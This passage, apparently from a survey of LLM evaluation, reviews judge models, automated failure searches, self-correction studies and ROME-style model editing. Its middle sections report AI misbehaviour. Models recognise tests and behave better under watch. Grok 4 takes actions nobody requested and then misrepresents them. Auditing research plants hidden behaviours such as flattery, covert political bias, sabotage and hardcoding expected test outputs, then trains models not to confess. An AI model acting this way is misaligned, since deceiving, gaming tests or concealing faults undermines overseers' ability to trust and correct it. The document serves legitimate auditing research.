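Using a model from another company to find errors may help less than expected. On the pairs that Hossain and colleagues used, the error correlation averaged 0.42 between strong judges from different companies and 0.40 among three versions of Gemini. Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster type of judge. The two types made correlated errors on most of the tests, although, according to the paper, disagreement among the human raters could explain some of the correlation.

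Mixing strong and weak judges produced more independent errors, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between the two groups. Adding five small open models to six strong judges raised their effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of their majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. Independence doesn't help if the new judges are too inaccurate. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. (A developer needs an answer key to find out which model is best.)

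*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a second reviewer more directly, with 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than the difference between the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude.

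This evidence is limited. Song excluded one set of Claude's reviews because they might have been edited. The experiment also used planted errors, so it doesn't measure how often Claude misses errors it makes naturally, which are the ones a different reviewer might help most to catch.

Tools such as calculators are more reliably independent, but they work only for errors that an outside check can reach.

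Debate is another possible remedy. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or another model decides who is right. Each debater has a reason to point out flaws in the other's case, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018. McAleese and colleagues recount that, by 2024, experiments had shown that debate could help judges answer questions about short stories they hadn't read, and that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

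In those experiments, the debaters had the story and could use it to support the truth. Two models that share a misconception have no such advantage over the judge. The rules can require one of them to argue against the false answer, but it may not know the fact that would prove its case. Debate looks more promising when at least one model knows the right answer but is outvoted. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

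## How can failures that nobody has named be discovered?

A judge can find an error only if somebody asks the question that brings it out. If a model is unreliable about vascular surgery and nobody asks about it, even a perfect judge will report nothing. Searching for failures therefore means choosing the questions as well. A program can do this by trying some inputs, having a judge score the answers, and using the scores to decide what to try next.

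A good search finds rare errors with far fewer questions than random sampling. But its results don't show how often users encounter errors, because the search focuses on the subjects where the model does worst.

### Searching Wikipedia for gaps

Song and colleagues call their search for gaps in models' knowledge stochastic error ascent. They couldn't afford to test every paragraph from 7.1 million Wikipedia pages, so they looked for a subset S of the paragraphs that would

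maximise T(S), subject to cost(S) < C

where C is the budget and T(S) is the share of questions about S that the model answers wrongly. Taken literally, one paragraph on which the model fails every question would be a perfect solution. In practice, the program keeps adding paragraphs until it has spent the budget.

The search starts with 40 random paragraphs from 13 broad subjects. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, and the tested model answers them. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, that paragraph becomes a source for the next round.

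The program then retrieves paragraphs that resemble the sources. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the program compares two lists a and b with

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings. To save time, it compares page summaries first, then paragraphs within the best-matching pages. It collects the 50 closest matches to each source and picks 40 of the collected paragraphs at random to test next.

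Some sources are isolated failures, so the program averages the error rates of the paragraphs each source led to, directly or through later rounds. If a source led to three paragraphs with error rates of 60%, 40% and 20%, the average is 40%, which is below the cut-off of 50%, so the program stops searching near that source.

Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions (20 × 40 × 25). Writing them cost about $28 to $33 for each of the eight tested models, and answering them cost between $0.35 and $48. When random choice replaced the retrieval step, the overall error rate barely rose as the search went on. Without pruning, the search fell behind the full version after a few rounds.

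*AutoBencher* (2024) also looks for hard questions, but it starts with a topic, such as history or economics, and retrieves pages about it to build a benchmark. Song and colleagues compared 2,000 questions from AutoBencher with 2,000 from their own search. The average error rate was 0.30 on AutoBencher's questions and 0.38 on theirs.

They also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, a method that uses no encyclopaedia, for the same budget. This comparison is much less informative because they counted failed paragraphs for their own method and failed tasks for the other. A failed paragraph may concern one artist's exhibitions, while a failed task may show that a model can't carry out three instructions in order, so a developer might well prefer finding one such task to finding 40 such paragraphs.

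Five college students checked 1,000 of the questions against the source paragraphs and found every answer present and correct. Given that result, the true share of answers that don't match their source is probably below 0.3%. But the students didn't check whether Wikipedia was right, or whether each question had only one right answer. One question was about which event had included a certain photographic series. A series can appear at several events, so an option marked wrong could also be correct.

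The researchers then retested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions it had missed, this time with the relevant text, and it got only 28.6% right. They conclude that it mostly relied on what it had learned in training instead of the text. Faults in the questions or the supplied text could also have lowered the score. But if the researchers are right, finding a gap in a model's knowledge and giving it the relevant text may not fix its answer.

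### Letting a model invent the tests

Wikipedia is a good source of factual questions, but not of instructions to follow or puzzles to solve. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist and the subject can be the same model.

The system keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round, the scientist receives a sample from the archive and writes a new type of task as a Python program, with instructions and a scoring rule. GPT-4o judges answers that no simple rule can score. The scientist discards tasks that are too similar to old ones. The system then records each remaining task as a capability if the subject consistently solves it and as a failure if the subject consistently doesn't.

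With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. One task was to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o reversed and capitalised the words but didn't replace "dog". About a fifth of the tasks proposed at the end of the run were still new, so the search hadn't found all of the model's abilities or failures.

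People in an online survey considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic verdicts matched theirs fairly well, with an F1 of 0.86, but were slightly too favorable and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight appears to be a mistake. The task described an object that looks from the side like a rectangle with a triangle on top, and GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid, which looks like a triangle from the side. The answer also put the apex 3 units above the base but gave the total height as 5. When scoring misses an error like this, the system records a failure as a capability.

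*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) divides the search among three roles. One model, the Examiner, splits a subject such as coding into topics. A Questioner writes five questions on each topic, then writes more, guided by the ones the tested model answered worst. An Assessor reads the failures and suggests new topics for the Examiner to add. GPT-4 supplies the reference answers and scores the tested model's answers out of ten, and a score of three or less counts as an error.

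The share of questions that exposed an error ranged from 69.0% for Llama 2 7B to 21.5% for Llama 3 70B, both of which are now old. Three people then checked 150 examples. They found 98% of the questions reasonable, but only 87.3% of GPT-4's reference answers correct, and they agreed with its verdicts 88.7% of the time. If every disputed verdict were a false alarm and the rate were the same for all models, false alarms would make up

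11.3 / 21.5 ≈ 53%

of the errors reported for Llama 3 70B. The real share is probably lower, since some disputed verdicts must have been missed errors. But the stronger the tested model, the more a given number of bad verdicts distorts the list.

Llama 2 7B improved more after training on questions from a search for its own weaknesses than after training on questions from a search for GPT-3.5's. This is some evidence that the search found real weaknesses specific to each model.

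### Grouping failures by skill

These searches can produce thousands of failed questions, and a developer who had to read them all would be doing the slow work that automation was supposed to replace. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the next step, finding what the failed questions have in common. It starts with a benchmark and a record of which questions the model got right, so it discovers patterns rather than individual errors.

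A language model first describes the skill that each question in a benchmark requires. An embedding model converts these descriptions into lists of numbers. A clustering program uses the numbers to group similar questions, then divides each group into smaller groups until it reaches single questions. Starting from the smallest groups and working up, the language model writes a description of each group that covers all the groups inside it. The result is a tree of skills, with the whole benchmark at the top.

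On the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of questions that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships, a difference that its overall score would not show.

A small group can have a low score by chance, so EvalTree applies a statistical test. If the model's true accuracy on a group of n questions were τ, the probability that it would get k or fewer right is

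P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) τⁱ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n. Suppose that a developer sets τ at 60%. A model that gets 9 of 20 questions right has an accuracy of only 45%, but a model at the threshold would do that badly about 13% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a problem. For 45 right out of 100, the probability is about 0.2%.

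EvalTree reports a group as a weakness only if its reasonably large subgroups also fail the test. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, reporting "algebra" would mislead the developer, so the program continues down the tree. EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of tests, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. With 200 groups and a 5% significance level, a model exactly at the threshold in every group would fail about ten tests by chance.

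The researchers tested whether EvalTree finds the right weaknesses by making up results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. EvalTree identified them more accurately than two earlier methods. They also tested its written descriptions of weaknesses on real models. Given only a description, a language model picked out matching questions from a separate test set, and the tested models did worse on these than on questions that matched the other methods' descriptions. A developer could therefore use EvalTree's descriptions to predict where a model would fail on new questions.

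A reported weakness can also come from a flaw in the benchmark. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked well below Zephyr-7B, a much smaller model, on prompts described as being about inclusive and ethical communication. Zeng and colleagues found that many of these prompts were toxic requests, and that voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. Automatically correcting this apparent weakness would have trained GPT-4 to comply with toxic requests.

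### Agents that probe behaviour in conversation

Some unwanted behaviour appears only after several exchanges, or when the model has access to tools such as email. Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic, searches for such behaviour. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore. An AI agent called the auditor then talks to the tested model, playing the users and simulating the tools. Afterwards, Petri scores and summarises the model's behaviour. For the first release, described in *Petri*, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and help with harmful requests.

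Many models can recognise a test and may behave better because of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore uses a classifier that reads each message the auditor is about to send and asks for a rewrite if the message seems implausible. Together with revised seed instructions, this reduced the rate at which Claude models recognised a test by a median of 47.3%. The rate counts only cases where the model explicitly stated that it was being tested, so models may have recognised tests more often than was measured.

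With the added realism, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and concluded that the opportunities to misbehave had become so inconspicuous that some models overlooked them. The decrease therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models had become safer.

Version 2.0 of Petri added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. Researchers come up with them by brainstorming, reading about real incidents and talking to colleagues. They have to imagine a situation in which the model might do something wrong, but they don't have to know what. For example, Petri gave Grok 4 a high score for deceiving users, but it was researchers reading the transcripts who noticed that the model often took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

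Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026, as Sean Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. According to Anthropic, an optional add-on called Dish now runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use. Petri also works with Bloom, a program that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Researchers use Petri to look for faults and to test repairs.

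### Can an agent find a flaw that someone planted?

When an audit finds faults in an ordinary model, nobody knows how many it missed. Researchers can test an auditor by training a model to have a particular fault and checking whether the auditor finds it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that, in an early test, an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours.

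Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

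The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could chat with the tested model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over 16 runs on every model.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
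| Transcripts from the first version of Petri | 30.9% |
| A way of altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Responses that began with words chosen for the model, on many prompts | 51.6% |
| The model's continuations of many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

For the two best tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it.

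The best tool averaged 58.0%, but success varied widely between models. The success rate was above 80% when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Developers don't know which of these models best resembles one with an accidental fault. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually in training, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces inside a model.

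Allowing ten guesses also makes the success rates look better than they would be in practice, because a developer would have to test all ten hypotheses, of which at most a few would be right. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an agent would report a serious fault in a sound model.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

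### Where searches don't look

Stochastic error ascent searches near failures it has already found, so its results depend on where it starts. If one in every 10,000 paragraphs covers a subject, starting with 40 random paragraphs gives about a 0.4% chance of including it. The search can still reach the subject through a chain of similar paragraphs, but only if the model fails on the paragraphs in that chain. It will probably miss an isolated gap in a subject that the model otherwise handles well.

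Song and colleagues tried to widen the search by training a small model to predict which paragraphs GPT-4o would fail on. The best version, trained on most of the 4,402 paragraphs from earlier searches, was right about 68% of the time on the held-out paragraphs. They concluded that it hadn't captured the pattern of failures well enough to be useful.

Searches without an encyclopaedia are instead limited to tasks that the model setting them can think of. That model may also share the tested model's misconceptions, as pairs of models often do, and accept the wrong answer. Having people write the scenarios avoids some of this but limits the search to situations they considered worth testing. Most of the original Petri scenarios involved high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, which are unlikely to reveal that a model flatters people or mentions goblins.

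An early list of suspicions can also narrow a search. In AuditBench, agents given Petri transcripts found a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that could only chat with the model. But they found an unusual concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents. After reading Petri's summaries, agents asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them. In half of these runs, they used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Running several searches separately and pooling the results might avoid this problem.

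### From a list of failures to their cause

Even a search that finds the right evidence may not lead to the right description. In AuditBench, one planted behaviour was to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents misread it as sycophancy. Another model was trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A tool that reads a model's activations found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

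Sheshadri and colleagues explain that checking a hypothesis is easy, but thinking of the right one is hard because there are so many possibilities. OpenAI's testers had the same difficulty with GPT-4o's sycophancy, which they noticed but didn't name.

Automatically written descriptions can also be too vague to act on. Song and colleagues had a language model summarise the errors from their Wikipedia search in several stages, from single questions up to groups of models. For GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, the summary listed weaknesses such as "Issues in Pattern Recognition" and "Inaccurate Data Synthesis". A developer couldn't easily tell from these what training data to collect. Knowing that the failed paragraphs were mainly about culture and the arts is more useful.

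Testing descriptions on new questions, as Zeng and colleagues did, helps separate useful descriptions from vague ones. But a description can predict failures accurately without explaining them. A model that does badly on trigonometry questions may not know the formulas, or it may know them and misread diagrams written out as text. A developer could distinguish these causes by asking for the formulas alone, then setting the same problems with the diagrams described in plain words. In the goblin case, counting words was enough to establish the pattern, but OpenAI had to examine its training process to find the reward that caused it. An outside auditor who can only talk to the model cannot examine how it was trained.

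## Can a model correct its answer once an error is suspected?

When a probe, a failed test or a judge casts doubt on an answer, the developer's simplest option is to return the answer to the model that wrote it and ask for a revision. If the model gets only an instruction such as "Check your answer", researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. The model can also revise with feedback, such as an error message from a tool, a passage from a source or a critic's comments.

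Feedback can flag an error with or without indicating how to fix it. In the study of arithmetic probes, the feedback only flagged a step as suspicious, and Gemma usually failed to fix the error. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has to find and fix the error by itself. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether models can do this.

### Early optimism

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, then comment on it and rewrite it up to four times. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, commented that this was slow, and rewrote the program to use the formula n(n + 1)/2.

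Across seven tasks and three models, including GPT-4, this procedure raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The largest gains came on tasks without a single right answer, such as writing an engaging conversational reply. On school mathematics, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

The models were bad at detecting their mathematical errors. About 75% of ChatGPT's first answers were right, but its feedback on 94% of all its first answers was that everything looked good. It must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, correction raised scores by more than five points.

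### The case against unaided revision

Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that revision usually made reasoning worse. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 got 191 right at first, 183 after one round of review and 178 after two. When the researchers used the answer key to stop it from revising answers that were already right, it got 195. GPT-4 could therefore fix four of its nine errors, but without the key its revisions introduced more errors than they fixed.

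Some earlier studies had reported success because they used the answer key in this way, which nobody can do when the right answers are unknown. Huang and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons did not account for the number of responses each method used. Revision takes several responses per question, so a fair comparison gives the other method the same number. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated school mathematics problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

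The other problem was a poor first prompt. One *Self-Refine* task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and the review instructions explained the task better than the original prompt did. With a clearer original prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), checked whether other studies had made fair comparisons. A test is unfair, for example, if the model can use a search engine for its revision but not for its first answer, because the improvement may come entirely from the search. The survey found no study in which prompting alone led to reliable self-correction on general tasks. Revision worked when reliable feedback came from outside the model, or when researchers had fine-tuned the model on a large amount of correction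 data. CRITIC, a system by Gou and colleagues, improved its answers when it could run code or search the web, but not when it relied only on the model's own assessment.

Exceptions included tasks whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately. Kamoi explained in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, an article in Communications of the ACM, that a model must detect an error before correcting it, and that many published successes involved tasks where a wrong answer was easy to recognise. Liangming Pan, first author on the early survey of automated correction, told the magazine that models favour their own output and that this bias grows with each round of revision. In his team's tests of six models, revision often improved the wording without improving the answer.

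Outside feedback doesn't always help either. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that all three tested models did worse when given hints about where the error was. Tyen and colleagues reported the opposite in 2024, so the effect of such hints may depend on the model, the task or the wording.

### Training a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train models directly to correct their own answers. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of problems from the MATH benchmark right at first, but only 41.4% after reviewing its work. It changed wrong answers to right ones on 4.6% of the problems and right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

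The researchers first fine-tuned a model on examples of successful revision. One version still lost accuracy when it reviewed its work. Another, also trained on examples of right answers staying right, corrected no wrong answers and made no right ones wrong. The researchers identified two causes. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, which differed from those the fine-tuned model made. Training also tended to produce a model that gave its best answer first and then changed little or nothing.

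SCoRe trains a model to correct its answers using reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The first stage improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. This prevents the model from improving only its first attempt. In the second stage, both attempts are rewarded, with a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

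After this training, the model's accuracy rose by 4.4 points when it reviewed its answers, whereas the original model's had fallen by 11.2. Most of the difference came from keeping right answers. The trained model changed right answers to wrong ones on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%, and corrected wrong answers on about 5.8%, up from 4.6%.

SCoRe trains a model without expert-written corrections, but a program has to compare each attempt with a reference answer during training, so the subject must have checkable answers. Kumar and colleagues reported results for mathematics and code.

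### The same mistake under another name

A model may fail to fix a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by changing who appeared to have made the mistake. In one version of the test, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui inserts the same wrong answer, in the same words, into the model's reply as if the model had written it. The model then continues the reply from that point.

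Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's own text) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A model that recovers equally well in both cases scores 0, and one that never recovers from errors in its own text scores 1.

The main experiment used 14 open models that don't go through a long reasoning phase before answering. The questions came from three sets: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors, and 448 solutions containing real errors by language models. The table shows how often the models reached the right final answer, averaged over all 14.

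| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Real model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own text | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own text, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. So in most of these cases, the models were already able to correct the error but didn't. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

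The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in daily use, because the models hadn't made the mistakes they were tested on. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made naturally and showed each model its own errors in a user message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could have caught at least that share in their own text, but the rest may have been beyond their abilities.

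Every item in the three main sets contains an error, so these results also can't show how often "Wait" would make a model change a correct answer.

### What the training examples leave out

People who write example answers to train a model usually submit a polished version without their false starts. Tsui counted expressions such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in collections of training examples. The median example contained none in five collections of ordinary answers, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Training on the ordinary collections would give a model few examples of a writer noticing a mistake and starting again.

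To test whether this matters, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot shrank by an average of 76.0% across the three sets. More than 98% of the examples did not involve mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of rechecking rather than new mathematical facts.

The 76.0% figure somewhat overstates the improvement. On school mathematics, the model recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own text, up from 1.9%. But its accuracy on errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also makes the blind spot smaller.

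Tsui found a related signal in the activations of two small models. Tsui took the average difference between the activations in the two versions of the test as a direction, then shifted a model's activations along it while the model processed an error in its own text. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised recovery on school mathematics from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so the word seems to work differently.

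These results suggest that developers shouldn't remove every false start from their training data. Examples of a mistake followed by its correction can teach a model to recheck its work, and models can write these examples without an expert's help.

### Models that recheck as they go

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers, which leaves room for a model to make a mistake, go back and try something else. In Tsui's tests, these models had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without the reasoning phase, recovered from 84.3% of errors in its own text with the phase on and 11.7% with it off. Adding "Wait" with the phase off raised the recovery rate to 86.8%.

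Researchers once tried to correct errors by asking a model for a second answer. Much of that correction now happens before the first answer, which may leave less for a second attempt to fix. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the largest and most consistent gains from self-correction on satisfiability puzzles, which ask for a set of true-or-false values that meets a list of conditions. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% on these puzzles, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%.

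Humanity's Last Exam gives a model fewer ways to check its answers. On multiple-choice questions from the exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. The net gain of 1.2 points was not statistically significant. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation, so the objection about revision's extra computation still applies. Companies have since released stronger models.

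Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models, including some reasoning models, on up to three tasks each. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-task combinations. Longer reasoning isn't a reliable fix, at least for small models. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that, beyond some point, longer reasoning during self-correction is associated with lower accuracy, even in small models trained to reason. Harder problems may cause both the longer reasoning and the errors.

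### Noticing an error without being asked

Users don't usually tell a model to look for mistakes. In *Mis-prompt*, Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 14,696 faulty prompts and tested 13 models on a sample of them without telling the models to check for errors. One prompt stated that Ortegal, a district in Spain, has three municipalities (it has four), named one and asked for the other two. GPT-4o gave two names, one of them wrong. When the researchers told it to check the question first, it pointed out the mistake.

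The models' average F1 was 47% for detecting that a prompt contained an error and 23% for correcting it accurately. Claude 3.5 did best, with 64% and 30%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

These results seem to conflict with Tsui's finding that models usually correct errors in a user's message. This may be because Tsui's messages state a wrong answer, which prompts the model to judge it. In the Ortegal prompt, the mistake is an assumption behind a question about something else.

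The scores also depend on what counts as good behaviour. GPT-4o had an F1 of only 6.5% for detecting spelling, grammar and punctuation mistakes, but many users would prefer it to ignore a typo and answer the question.

Fine-tuning on similar examples raised Qwen 2.5 32B's F1 from 51% to 98% for detection and from 27% to 71% for accurate correction. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the faulty prompts but took the correct ones from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned partly to distinguish GPT-4o's writing style from TriviaQA's.

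### When is a revision worth making?

Revision can fix wrong answers and break right ones. If a is the model's accuracy before revision, then

net gain = (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers flagged) × (share of those fixed) − a × (share of right answers flagged) × (share of those broken)

Suppose a detector flags 60% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The model then corrects half of the flagged wrong answers and changes a fifth of the flagged right ones to wrong answers. If it initially answers 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, it corrects 200 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 60 answers and makes 800 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 16 right answers wrong. The table shows what happens as initial accuracy rises and everything else stays the same.

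| Accuracy before revision | Fixed per 1,000 | Broken per 1,000 | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 16 | +4.4 |
| 90% | 30 | 18 | +1.2 |
| 95% | 15 | 19 | −0.4 |
| 99% | 3 | 20 | −1.7 |

Let R be the share of all wrong answers that revision fixes, and H the share of all right answers that it breaks. Revision raises accuracy only if

R/H > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers per wrong answer. It equals 4 at 80% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. In the example, R is 30% and H is 2%, so R/H is 15 and revision stops helping above 93.75% accuracy.

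Zhang derives an equivalent formula and gives real values for both rates. When Llama 3.1 70B reviewed its answers to yes-or-no reading questions, it fixed 35.0% of the wrong ones and broke 5.4% of the right ones. The first rate was about 6.4 times the second, but the model had started with about 8.4 right answers for every wrong one, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. On the same questions, Olmo 3.1 32B fixed only 20.7% of its wrong answers but broke 1.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

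A developer can try to avoid the damage by revising only some answers. Zhang trained classifiers to decide, from a model's first answer, whether to request a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. But in another case involving a test of causal reasoning, selective revision left accuracy at 56.1%, whereas revising everything raised it to 83.7%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory. Training the classifiers also required answers already marked right or wrong.

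R, the share of its own errors that a model fixes, may fall as models improve. On a set of mathematics problems, Li found that GPT-3.5 (66% accurate) fixed 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model (94% accurate) fixed 16.7%. Li attributes the difference to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. The evidence is weak because the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors and fixed five. If its true rate were the same as GPT-3.5's, it would still fix five or fewer about 15% of the time.

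Even if R stays at 30%, a more accurate model can break only a smaller share of its right answers before revision does more harm than good. The limit is 7.5% for a model with 80% accuracy, but only about 0.3% for one with 99% accuracy. The corrector therefore has to improve along with the model. If a developer installs a better model but keeps the old detector and revision prompt, revision may start to lower accuracy instead of raising it. The developer can find out only by measuring R and H again on answers already known to be right or wrong.

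## How is a correction written into the model itself?

To make a correction last, developers have to edit a few of the model's weights directly or train it further, because revising an answer leaves the model unchanged.

### What an edit request contains

A model editor works from a request with three parts: a prompt, the model's current answer and the answer it should give instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, give an example from CounterFact, a standard test of editing methods. The prompt is "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", the old answer is "French" and the new one is "English". (French is correct, since Darrieux was a French actress. CounterFact uses false replacements so that a model can't pass by already knowing the answer.)

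As the example shows, an editor can write a falsehood into a model as easily as a fact, so a person or another system must first find the error and supply the right answer. Automated search can sometimes do both. For instance, the Wikipedia search by Song and colleagues returned every failed question with the model's wrong answer and the right one from the source paragraph.

Researchers score edits on three measures. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompts used in the edit. Generalisation is how often it does so when those prompts are reworded, and locality is how often its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. If an edit corrects someone's birthplace, the model should give the new answer however the user words the question, but its answer about that person's employer shouldn't change.

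### Rewriting one fact

ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, first looks for where the model recalls the fact. It adds noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, so that the model no longer produces the answer. It then restores the original numbers at one token and layer at a time to find where this brings the answer back. Restoration often works best in a feed-forward component at the last token of the subject.

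ROME treats one matrix of weights in that component, W, as a store of paired entries. The key k* is the list of numbers that enters W when the model reads the end of "Danielle Darrieux". The list that comes out, Wk*, leads the model to "French". A numerical search finds a different output, v*, that leads it to "English". ROME then replaces W with

W' = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here v* − Wk* is the change that the output needs. The matrix C summarises the keys that arise in a large sample of ordinary text. The rest of the formula controls how much of the change other inputs receive. For any key k, the new output is

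W'k = Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

When k is k*, s equals 1 and the output is exactly v*. For the keys of other facts, s should be close to 0.

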